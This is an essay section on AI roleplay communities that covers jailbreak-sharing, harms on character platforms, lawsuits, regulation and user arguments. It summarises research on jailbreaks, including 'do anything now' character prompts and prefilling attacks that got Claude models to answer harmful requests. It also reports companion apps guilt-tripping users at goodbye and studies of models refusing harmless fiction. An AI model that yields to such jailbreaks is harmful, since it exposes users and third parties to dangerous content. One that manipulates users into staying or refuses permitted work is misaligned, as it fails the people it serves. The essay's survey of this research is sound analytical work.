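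Roleplayers' complaints about stock phrases were better founded. People who read tens of thousands of words of model-written fiction get tired of voices "barely above a whisper" and shivers running down spines. By 2024 they were sharing lists of such phrases, which they called slop, and asking for ways to ban them. Banning single tokens works badly, because the words in a cliché also have ordinary uses. Samuel Paech, who runs a creative writing benchmark, released a sampler in 2024 that detects when the model has written a whole banned phrase, then goes back to the start of the phrase and forces a different word. KoboldCpp soon added a version.

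A year later, in *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues compared model output with human writing. They found some patterns more than 1,000 times as often in the models' text, which in this case confirmed the hobbyists' complaints. Their sampler could suppress 8,000 patterns without harming quality, and extra training removed about 90% of the slop.

Researchers noticed chatbots' repetitive habits too. In 2024, Kobak and colleagues were counting words such as "delves" in millions of biomedical abstracts to estimate how many scientists were using chatbots. Prada (2026) reported in *The Strange Case of Elias Thorne* that chatbots from different companies kept giving characters that name. A roleplayer would be well placed to spot the repetition after seeing the name given to a lighthouse keeper and then to a duke, but there is no sign that roleplayers reported this one first.

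### Discoveries about safety

No developer learned of a danger from these findings. Longer contexts and better reasoning make models more useful, so companies had good reason to adopt them no matter who developed them. The best-studied evidence about safety comes from people who write and share jailbreaks, a group that overlaps with roleplayers but has different aims.

Shen, Chen and colleagues made the largest early study, *"Do Anything Now"* (2023). They collected 15,140 prompts, dated December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They grouped similar jailbreaks into 131 families and found 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. They then wrote 390 questions covering 13 kinds of forbidden content and put them to six models, with jailbreaks from the largest families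 attached.

Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. This supports monitoring these communities, since anyone could have found a serious failure by reading public posts. It also suggests that lack of information was not the only problem, because the developer had either not seen the oldest prompt or not managed to fix it.

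The study does not show that character cards would have revealed the same failures, because Shen and colleagues did not collect from roleplay card repositories. Many of the jailbreaks were a bit like very crude cards, in that they told the model to become a character with no rules. But the people who used them mostly wanted an answer and would have happily dropped the character once they had it, whereas roleplayers usually want the character.

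For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people from a range of backgrounds about their attacks on language models. Most were curious or enjoyed the challenge, and some worried about the harm models could do. The researchers concluded that the activity was manual and non-malicious, and depended heavily on people sharing what they found. They sorted the methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Roleplaying is one of the strategies, and related ones include building a fictional world and moving a request into another genre.

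Those interviews are good evidence of motives and methods, but 28 people willing to talk to researchers cannot show how many members of a forum are malicious. The participants were also working on early chatbots, whose safeguards a short paragraph could often get around. Both studies are best read as historical accounts, and newer studies increasingly collect every attempt instead of only the ones people chose to post.

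*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet et al., 2025) used ten months of dated conversations between real users and models. A jailbreak detector trained at the start missed more and more attacks as users changed their methods. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the share of attacks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. This is probably the best available evidence that fresh examples from ordinary users have practical value for safety and that this value declines as the examples age.

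Public competitions also record failed attempts, so they can produce a success rate, which no forum can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a contest in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Contestants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or roughly one in thirty. But contestants pursue goals that the organisers set, so they are unlikely to find a problem that only turns up when nobody is looking for it, such as a character who becomes cruel after a hundred friendly messages.

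Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue, may be the closest thing to a safety discovery from roleplay itself. Anthropic's documentation used to recommend it for keeping Claude in character. Roleplayers used it for that and to avoid refusals, since a model that seems to have started complying tends to carry on. In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion tested prefilling as an attack. Between prefilling and prompts that had worked on other models, they got every Claude model they tried to answer all 50 of their harmful requests. The hobbyists' practice therefore pointed to a real weakness. But security researchers had already described similar tricks in 2023, and it is hard to tell who noticed first because much of the discussion took place on Discord.

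### Noticing when a model changes

Roleplayers ought to be good at detecting changes a provider hasn't announced. The best-documented case is from AI Dungeon in April 2021. Latitude, the company behind the game, began testing a filter without warning to block sexual content involving minors, which OpenAI had found in some players' stories. Players noticed almost immediately, partly because the filter also blocked harmless text, such as "8-year-old laptop". Latitude published an explanation the next day and admitted it should have warned players.

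Something similar happened in February 2023 with Replika, an app whose users talk to a single long-term companion. Users found that their companions had started rejecting sexual roleplay, and they compared their experiences on Reddit before the company clearly explained the change.

Both groups were right, and fast, but a warning message or a sudden rejection is hard to miss. It would be more useful to know whether roleplayers can detect a small shift, such as villains becoming slightly more apologetic after an update. There is no comparable documented case of that.

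Other users have caught less obvious problems. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. Users complained for weeks. Anthropic later acknowledged that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting, and that privacy rules had limited its engineers' access to the conversations they needed. Developers hold far more data than any forum, but in this case having the data wasn't enough. Many of the complaints came from programmers, who can demonstrate broken code more easily than roleplayers can demonstrate a flat character.

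A case from July 2026 shows how quickly users can investigate strange model behavior together. According to *What Claude Saw Below* (2026), examples of a glitch that produced bizarre replies from Claude began circulating on Twitter on 27 July. A blogger had published a more systematic analysis by the next day, and by the 29th the discussion was spreading to Reddit and the forum LessWrong. The glitch seemed largely confined to Claude Opus 5 and the version before it. It was easy to reproduce in temporary chats, but many users could not reproduce it with Claude's memory feature on. As with AI Dungeon's hidden use of GPT-2, people were comparing results from setups that differed in ways they hadn't thought to mention. *What Claude Saw Below* does not identify any of the early reports it traces as coming from a roleplayer.

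Successes like these have to be weighed against false alarms. Users often complain on forums that a model has become worse, and some of these complaints must have causes other than a change in the model. A chat may have outgrown its context window, or the user may have changed a preset. Some people get used to a model and start to notice its habits. Nobody appears to have counted how many such complaints turned out to be right. Until someone does, a burst of complaints is a good reason for a developer to rerun its tests, but weak evidence of what has changed.

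## The case that the harms come first

People who mainly want to contain roleplay communities and people who want to learn from them both start from the fact that hobbyists share what they find. Someone patient works out how to get past a model's refusals and saves the method in a preset. A beginner can then download the preset and apply it to every character without knowing how it works. A harmful trick can spread within days, just as a useful one can, and usually nobody in the community has the job of stopping it.

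The benefits also look small to people who hold this view, since the best-known discoveries were not about safety. The harms include sexualised child characters, theft and possibly deaths. Someone who weighs them this way can agree that hobbyists sometimes notice things first and still think developers and governments should concentrate on restricting them.

### What Graphika counted

Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, published the largest public survey of harmful characters, *Character Flaws*, in March 2025. Its analysts searched five of the most visited character sites by keyword for characters active at the end of January 2025. They also collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight subreddits over six months and grouped them by meaning. In addition, they read archived 4chan threads and public Discord servers.

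The analysts found over 10,000 characters labelled as sexualised minors or as sexual roleplay involving minors. Nearly all were on one card repository, which had 7,140 under one kind of label and about 4,000 under another. The other four sites had only a little over 100.

That gap is good evidence for containment because it suggests that an operator's rules greatly affect what people publish. But the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Some platforms block searches for suspicious terms, and Graphika describes users who get around this by disguising a character's age or searching through outside catalogues. A keyword search would miss many of those characters.

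The main limit of the count is that it describes what people published, not what any model wrote. The analysts counted labels and did not converse with any of these characters, and the law would restrict such testing in many countries. A card may get a refusal from one model and compliance from another. The two label counts could also overlap, and without a total for the repository we can't tell what share of its cards they represent.

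Violent extremism was much rarer. No site had more than 50 characters in that category out of its tens or hundreds of thousands, so the share was at most half a percent.

The analysts gave no total for characters that promote eating disorders or self-harm, but several of those they talked to encouraged disordered eating. Most of these came from networks on X and Tumblr that existed long before chatbots, so it would be wrong to blame roleplay hobbyists for them. The analysts also got similar text quite easily from general-purpose chatbots. A ready-made character is still worse in one respect, because a person who is already ill can find it by searching for its name.

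The communities disagreed about limits. Reddit users largely agreed that under-18s should not be on platforms with explicit content, and some thought sexualised child characters went too far. Contributors to 4chan's technology board showed little concern. Many creators tag disturbing characters so that others can avoid them, a habit they took from fan fiction. The tags also make these characters easier to find for people who are looking for them.

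Graphika's account of how these groups work is in some ways more worrying than its totals. Members hold weekly card-writing competitions, take commissions and keep a public ranking of how well each model handles roleplay, including explicit roleplay. Readers use this ranking, which a safety researcher might admire as volunteer testing, to choose the model that will refuse them least.

The count is almost two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated it. The closest later work measured conversations. In September 2025, two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported on 50 hours of chats in which adults used Character.AI accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The testers picked the characters and decided what counted as harmful, so this is not the rate an ordinary child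 would encounter. Academics have since used a fairer method, comparing the rates of unsafe responses across platforms with a fixed set of questions.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after long conversations with several Character.AI characters, in which she confided suicidal thoughts. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with one character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families followed. In their complaints, the families accused the platform of exposing children to sexual content and encouraging self-harm, suicide or violence.

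In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. In early 2026, before the case reached trial, Character.AI agreed to settle it and four others, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders, joined the settlement, whose terms are not public.

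The complaints give good evidence that these children used the service heavily and talked to it about suicide. No court has decided whether the characters contributed to their deaths. The number of deaths can't show whether they did, because about 10 in 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 200 in a group of two million teenagers would die by suicide each year without chatbots. The families' argument therefore depends on what the characters wrote and whether a careful company would have stopped it.

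The most detailed allegations now come from Kentucky, whose attorney general sued in January 2026 and filed an unredacted complaint in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), a Reuters report, describes chats from 2025 in which characters encouraged self-harm and starvation. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children. It also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a character had turned abusive. If that is accurate, the company had at least one direct warning that spring.

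It is unclear how the quoted chats came about, including what the cards said and how many replies the users rejected. That matters a lot to a researcher studying how a model usually behaves, but less to a court deciding whether a product was safe for children, because even a rare reply can do harm.

Oberoi (2026) reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that a journalist tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour in October 2026 and could not. The company had added safeguards since 2025, so the result is mildly encouraging about the current product but is weak evidence about the earlier one.

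Pennsylvania brought a different kind of case in May 2026, alleging that characters presented themselves as licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists. Families have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, beginning with the parents of a 16-year-old in August 2025, so there are similar accusations about the default assistant persona.

Character.AI's bankruptcy has made it less likely that a jury will decide these questions. A Chapter 11 filing generally pauses private lawsuits against the company, although states can still enforce laws that protect the public. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposes to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Anyone with an unsettled claim would then normally have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, not from the buyer.

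### Dependence and young users

Dependence probably affects far more people than the harms that reach court, but it is harder to define. The best evidence that companies encourage it comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues. They examined 1,200 user goodbyes to companion apps. In more than a third, the app replied with a tactic such as guilt-tripping the user or hinting that they were about to miss out. In experiments with 3,300 adults, the most effective replies of this kind increased engagement after the goodbye up to fourteenfold.

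Unlike most research in this area, the experiments show cause and effect. But they measured only a few extra minutes or messages, and a person who stays to argue with a clingy chatbot is not necessarily dependent on it. One of the apps never used these tactics, so they seem to be a design choice. SillyTavern's volunteers have less reason to make that choice because they earn nothing from longer chats, though the author of a character card can still write a clingy character.

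In a 2025 trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence. The researchers assigned people to types of conversation but let them decide how long to talk, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk more.

The same difficulty applies to a Gallup study that 404 Media reported in November 2026, in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. This makes it hard to argue that AI has replaced friends for most of them, but it does not rule out serious harm to the remaining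 7%, more than a thousand people in the sample. The survey also covered AI companionship in general, and someone who confides in an ordinary assistant may never have seen a character card.

Many minors used character platforms. State attorneys general count more than 2.1 million accounts belonging to minors among Character.AI's 21 million American accounts, or about one in ten. Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the holders of these accounts declared they were under 18. The count leaves out children who lied about their age, and it may include people with several accounts more than once.

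No similar figure exists for frontends. SillyTavern has no central accounts, and nobody checks users' ages. Setting it up takes some effort and usually either a payment card or a good graphics card, which must keep out some children, but not determined ones.

### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

Roleplay also costs outside businesses money, because some of it uses stolen access to models. A business that uses a model through a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock has an access key, which works like a password. Employees sometimes publish keys by accident, often in code on GitHub. Thieves find them, check which models they unlock, and use or resell the access while the business pays.

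In 2024, the security firm Permiso deliberately left a key exposed and recorded what happened. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that thieves used the account to run a sexual roleplay service. Wiz, another security firm, describes what seems to be the same campaign and counts about 75,000 successful requests in 48 hours. Some of the output sexualised children. Wiz infers which roleplay site the traffic was going to, but the site's involvement remains unproven.

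One baited account can't show how common this is. Graphika found eight services advertised on 4chan that provided access to proprietary models, some of it through resold keys. It also found free code for checking whether a key still worked, which together with the services suggests an established trade. Sysdig, which named the practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024, estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day in the worst case.

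Amazon changed its rules in October 2024 so that its automatic response to a leaked key also blocks access to Bedrock. Cheap open-weight models may have prevented more theft than this change did, since there is little reason to steal access to models that cost less than a dollar per million tokens, but nobody seems to have measured the effect of either.

The thefts complicate the case for learning from these communities. In 2024, the most capable proprietary models were expensive for anyone writing long stories, so some of what forum users knew about them must have come from stolen access. A developer who treats those users as testers would be relying partly on people who were stealing from its customers. Most roleplayers presumably pay for their tokens or run a model at home, but no one has published a figure.

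### Exposed conversations and real people

Roleplay logs are unusually sensitive because people write things to a character that they would not tell anyone they know. In 2024, a hacker copied the database of the companion site Muah.AI, which held 1.9 million email addresses and the prompts users wrote for their characters. Some prompts sought sexual content involving children, and many of the addresses identified their owners. In October 2025, Cybernews found that two other companion apps had left 43 million messages from about 400,000 users open to anyone who knew where to look.

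Running a model yourself avoids this only if you set it up properly. In April 2025, the security company UpGuard reported that anyone on the internet could reach about 400 servers running llama.cpp, the model-hosting program mentioned earlier. Some of the servers were leaking users' prompts. In a day's worth of leaked text, the researchers found 108 roleplay stories, five of which involved children.

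Those 108 stories are a tiny sample from badly configured servers, but unlike most evidence about roleplay, they were not chosen for publication. They suggest that stories with sexualised child characters are a small minority of private use but not rare. At a rate of 5%, 100,000 active stories would include about 5,000 with such characters.

Character.AI's users face a different kind of exposure, through the sale of the company. Its platform stores chats about self-harm, eating disorders and sex with users' profiles and IP addresses. Constantin reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) that 42 attorneys general had asked the bankruptcy court to stop the auction. The data also includes risk scores that the company assigned to flagged users, so it evidently had some way to identify people who might be in trouble.

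The court had already ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale, after pressure from the states, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). On 2 December, the company announced that a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs, had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the platform's technology and certain other assets. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale of data to a data buyer, on the grounds that the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their chats. The sale excludes under-18s' accounts and data, but this would presumably not protect a child who claimed to be an adult.

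The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026. Whatever it decides, the case is a warning to anyone who wants to study such logs, because Character.AI's users wrote theirs under a privacy policy that said the company did not sell personal information for money.

Some people harmed by characters never used the software. In October 2024, a father discovered a Character.AI character based on his daughter, whose former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. The company removed it after he complained. Journalists later found characters based on two dead British teenagers, and Graphika found others based on celebrities, mass killers and a victim of police violence. These cases are well documented, and the harm doesn't depend on what the model writes, since the character's existence alone can distress a family. A platform can delete such a character when someone complains,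 but not the copies that people have already downloaded as cards.

### Age rules and companion chatbot laws

Character.AI went further than most companies when it barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. It said it would check ages with its own software and outside verification services, and it still let teenagers make one-off stories and videos. The states were not satisfied, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) argues that the limits are incomplete and that nothing requires a new owner to keep them.

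California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and does compel some things. It covers systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must:

- make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled
- have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and publish it
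- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a human
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's suicide prevention office how often they refer users to crisis services. These reports could eventually provide better figures on harm than any of the studies above.

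The law fits Character.AI well but is much harder to apply to SillyTavern, where a volunteer wrote the program, a stranger wrote the character card, and the user chose the model and may also run it. The duties fall on whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to people in California, and it is not obvious who that is in SillyTavern's case. A router or model provider might count, but it receives only assembled prompts and may not know that the user is a minor.

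Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in October 2025. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, and he argued that it could amount to a total ban for minors. New York had already passed a law, which took effect that November, requiring reminders and a procedure for suicidal users.

Federal action has been slower. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The following month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a national framework that would override many state AI laws, but it exempted child safety laws.

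Other countries have mostly used existing laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age check. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom confirmed in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act can cover characters that users make and share. Australia's online safety regulator has come closest to regulating hobbyists. In October 2025, it sent legal notices to four companion services, one of which also runs a card repository. Since March 2026, its industry codes have required age checks before such services provide sexual or self-harm material. In December 2025, China published draft rules for human-like AI that included a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

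Almost all of these rules apply to companies that run a service. They could do a lot to protect the teenagers who made up much of Character.AI's audience, but very little about a character card that someone runs at home.

### Where restricted users go

The usual reply is that restrictions push users towards open-weight models and less careful services. There is some evidence that users try to move. Graphika sorted the Reddit posts it collected into five broad themes, including recommendations of platforms with fewer restrictions. One of the eight subreddits was named for people who had left Character.AI. The shift towards open-weight models in OpenRouter's data is also consistent with this, though lower prices could also explain it. We can't tell from forum posts how many people left or how many just gave up.

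Better evidence comes from age checks on pornography. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared American states that passed laws requiring these checks with similar states that did not. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%. Searches for its main rival, which did not comply, rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The study measured searches rather than visits, and adults made many of those searches. The results still suggest that a rule some sites ignore will mainly benefit those sites.

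Research on banned communities gives more support to restriction. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two groups that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but members of one group also became more hostile.

Roleplay could well follow the same pattern. Switching from Character.AI to a less restrictive website takes a minute, so a rule that binds only the largest platform will probably push many of its users to competitors. Setting up a frontend takes an evening of reading instructions, and many fourteen-year-olds won't bother. Those who do will get no crisis messages or risk scores, and they will have no company to complain to.

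This is a reason to apply age rules to every hosted service, but to expect them to do little elsewhere. No later law can withdraw the copies of open-weight models that people already have. Supporters of containment can fairly answer that restrictions are useful even if some people get around them. They would also say that the operators of card repositories are identifiable, and that removing labelled child characters from a single repository would have eliminated nearly everything in Graphika's largest count. Some of those cards would reappear elsewhere, but fewer people would come across them by accident.

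## The case for roleplay as a legitimate use

Filters inconvenience adults writing lawful fiction more than anyone else. These writers argue that fiction needs villains, and that an adult who may write a murderer's monologue alone should be free to write one with a model's help. A model that plays the murderer convincingly has done what the writer asked, so a researcher who records the result as misbehaviour is mistaken.

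Users also say that most roleplay is ordinary play. The available counts support this, though by a smaller margin than the 15.4% adult share in OpenRouter's data suggests. In April 2021, a player of AI Dungeon used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand stories. He searched 188,000 of them for sexually explicit words and found them in 31%, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Searching the stories should catch scenes that a label based on the opening would miss, so 31% may be nearer the truth, at least for that game. But players didn't ask for all of those scenes. Some complained that they had tried to mount a dragon in order to travel and the game had produced a sexual scene.

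### What people get from it

One player, Mimi, told Wired that she had written over a million words with the game, including poetry, Twilight Zone parodies and erotic adventures. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quotes a married man who used the game to explore sexual fantasies because his wife did not share them and he did not want to be unfaithful. Another player, CabbieCat, used it to work through experiences of child sexual abuse, and valued being able to pause or edit a scene at will because that control made the scene safe. The same editing tools make a roleplay transcript poor evidence about a model.

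These accounts are sincere, but they come from people who were angry at losing something, and they can't show how common such benefits are. Research on companion apps is mixed. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, who also conducted the study of manipulative goodbyes in the previous section, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include people who had been harmed and quit.

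The study closest to roleplay is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), in which Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. People who used characters for companionship tended to report lower well-being, especially if they used them heavily and had little support from other people. This may be because unhappy people are more likely to seek out companions. The result is also weak evidence about people who want a good pirate story rather than companionship, and nobody seems to have done a comparable study of people who use frontends.

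### When a refusal is a fault

Suppose someone adds a villain named Silas Pike to Agnes's lighthouse. He lights false beacons to wreck ships, then sells the cargo. His card describes him as charming and remorseless. Users of such cards complain about three things. The model may drop the character to say that it can't continue, it may add a lecture on the ethics of wrecking, or Silas may tearfully confess in his third reply. The confession is the hardest to detect automatically because the model hasn't refused anything, but has changed Silas's personality.

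*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi et al., 2025) tested how well models play characters at four moral levels. Average scores for faithfulness to the character fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous to 2.62 for villains. Models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression. Models with strong safety training did especially badly, and general chatbot ability was a poor predictor of how well a model played a villain. So users have a real complaint, although the scores don't show how much of the problem comes from safety training and how much from the difficulty of writing a subtle liar.

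Developers have their own reasons to call this a defect. A model that cannot keep Silas wicked has failed to follow a harmless instruction, and it may fail in the same way for a novelist or a game studio. Models are also known to refuse needlessly outside fiction. Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest from 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, and found that Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright.

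Pointless refusals in roleplay may also make models less safe. A writer whose villain keeps apologising may install a preset that discourages refusals, and the preset could easily weaken refusals that matter in other chats. Ordinary writers would have less reason to install such presets if models made fewer pointless refusals, though people who want harmful material would still have a reason to.

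Platform builders already treat a mid-story refusal as a malfunction. AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* calls it a "model hallucination" that some models produce because of censored training data, and advises players to retry. "Hallucination" is the wrong word, because developers train models to refuse and the model is applying that training in the wrong place. But the advice to retry makes sense, because leaving a refusal in the chat may make another more likely.

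Not every refusal in a story is a mistake. Silas can boast of poisoning a customs officer without giving a working recipe for the poison, and a fictional setting doesn't make usable instructions safer. A cruel character's dialogue can also harm a suicidal teenager, even if it contains no instructions. The users' case is strongest for adults who know they are reading fiction, but a model often can't identify them.

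### What developers allow

OpenAI promised in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that people could create with its models "without arbitrary restrictions". The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then rules it can vary by product or the user's age, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

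This scheme suits roleplay quite well. OpenAI notes that a person with API access can be both developer and user, so a hobbyist's preset can carry a developer's authority. The model's own earlier replies carry no authority. Thirty replies as Silas may influence the style of the next one, but under the Spec they should not change which rules apply to it.

The Spec's fixed rules prohibit sexual content involving minors. The February 2025 version allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on it. OpenAI organised the current version, dated 29 October 2026, around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared this version with its predecessor and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions essentially the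 same.

OpenAI has been more hesitant about erotica in ChatGPT itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode in October 2025. The company delayed it twice, then shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority (*OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). There was still no launch date that September (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). Teenagers got tighter limits in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that uses no romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings.

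The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, lists refusing to engage with fiction among the signs of excessive caution. It compares Claude to an actor who takes on other voices while keeping the same values, and it does not count playing a part that the user has set up as lying. But Anthropic's usage policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, bans sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, with no exception for adults.

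The terms for open-weight models vary even more. Google's February 2024 policy for its Gemma models bans sexual chatbots but makes an exception for artistic work. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which places no limits on content, so hobbyists running it at home can't breach the licence through what they generate. Criminal law still applies, and a company that hosts the model can add its own rules.

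Silas is therefore acceptable to all of these developers, but they differ on an explicit scene between two adults, which Anthropic's rules prohibit and DeepSeek's licence does not restrict. Refusing that scene would be correct behaviour for an Anthropic model and hard to explain for a DeepSeek one. Anyone who counts over-refusals needs to name the policy and its date, and should not rely on the model's account of it. For example, a poster on OpenAI's community forum asked ChatGPT about the promised adult mode and was told that explicit content would never be allowed, which contradicted Altman's announcement.

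### The AI Dungeon filter

The best-documented fight over enforcing such rules began in April 2021. Wired found that players had been posting warnings since the game's first months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. This is one of the clearest cases of roleplayers noticing a safety failure early, but their warnings did not lead to an adequate fix. Latitude, the company behind the game, added an optional safe mode that hid suggestions containing certain words. OpenAI required most of its customers to use its content filters but exempted Latitude.

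That April, a new monitoring system showed OpenAI that some players' prompts were leading the game to write sexual stories about children, and OpenAI demanded immediate action. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude recalls that it had to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude feared a shutdown and built its own filter.

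Latitude switched on the filter without warning on 26 April. Besides the eight-year-old laptop mentioned earlier, it flagged a story about a ballerina's twisted ankle just after the player swore. It stopped another player, whose character was a mother, from hugging her children goodbye. The first version also banned players automatically, some of them by mistake.

Then players learned that staff might read their private stories. Latitude explained on Discord that a reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked mistaken, but might look through the player's other stories if it looked correct. Nick Walton, the chief executive, told Vice that people read stories only in very few cases. At about the same time, players learned that an outsider had used a security flaw to get into Latitude's systems and had read their stories. The intrusion took place between 15 and 19 April, according to AI Dungeon's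 *2021 API Vulnerability*.

Many of them cancelled their subscriptions or left hostile reviews. The game's rating on Google Play fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6 within weeks, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. The volunteers who ran an unofficial Discord server effectively closed it so they could sleep. NovelAI, a new rival built on an open-weight model, gained more than 6,000 members on its own server in a few days, before it had a product.

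Few of the players quoted at the time defended sexual stories about children. One wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept a ban on them, but feared the company would keep extending it. CabbieCat, the player who had used the game to deal with past abuse, did not feel the changes protected people like them. They compared the discovery to finding "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

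Players then found unsafe material, which the company had missed, in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model to the game. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then discovered that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data. Some players had lost their accounts over passages that the model wrote. This is Latitude's version, and the company had an interest in sharing the blame, but reports of unwanted sexual scenes since 2019 make it believable. A reviewer who took these players' stories as a record of what they wanted would have accused innocent people and missed a fault in the model.

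Latitude ended human review in August 2021. Under an agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Latitude's own models would handle the request when a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter. This was slower but let the story continue. In its current AI Dungeon guidebook, Latitude promises never to moderate unpublished single-player stories. The program generates several replies and delivers one that passes a filter aimed at child sexual exploitation. No person reviews the blocked replies, and the player faces no penalty.

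### What players have agreed to

The episode gives users a strong objection to treating roleplay as a source of evidence. Someone who accepts a company's terms of service to play a game has not knowingly volunteered their sexual fantasies for study. Latitude's 2021 announcement shows how easily a company can mix study with other purposes. Latitude told players that it reviewed flagged content to improve the model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. A player could accept the last two purposes and still object to the first.

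Surveillance also makes the evidence a poor sample of what people do in private, because users who expect someone to read their chats will write differently or leave, as many did when they moved to NovelAI.

The counterargument is that a provider can't responsibly ignore severe abuse. OpenAI's monitoring in 2021 found a real problem, and some of the harms in the previous section were discovered only because somebody looked. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to search for it. OpenAI now searches and acts on what it finds. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but published no baseline, so it is hard to tell whether that is many or few. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists warnings and temporary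 pauses in access to ChatGPT, both added in November, among new measures against child sexual abuse.

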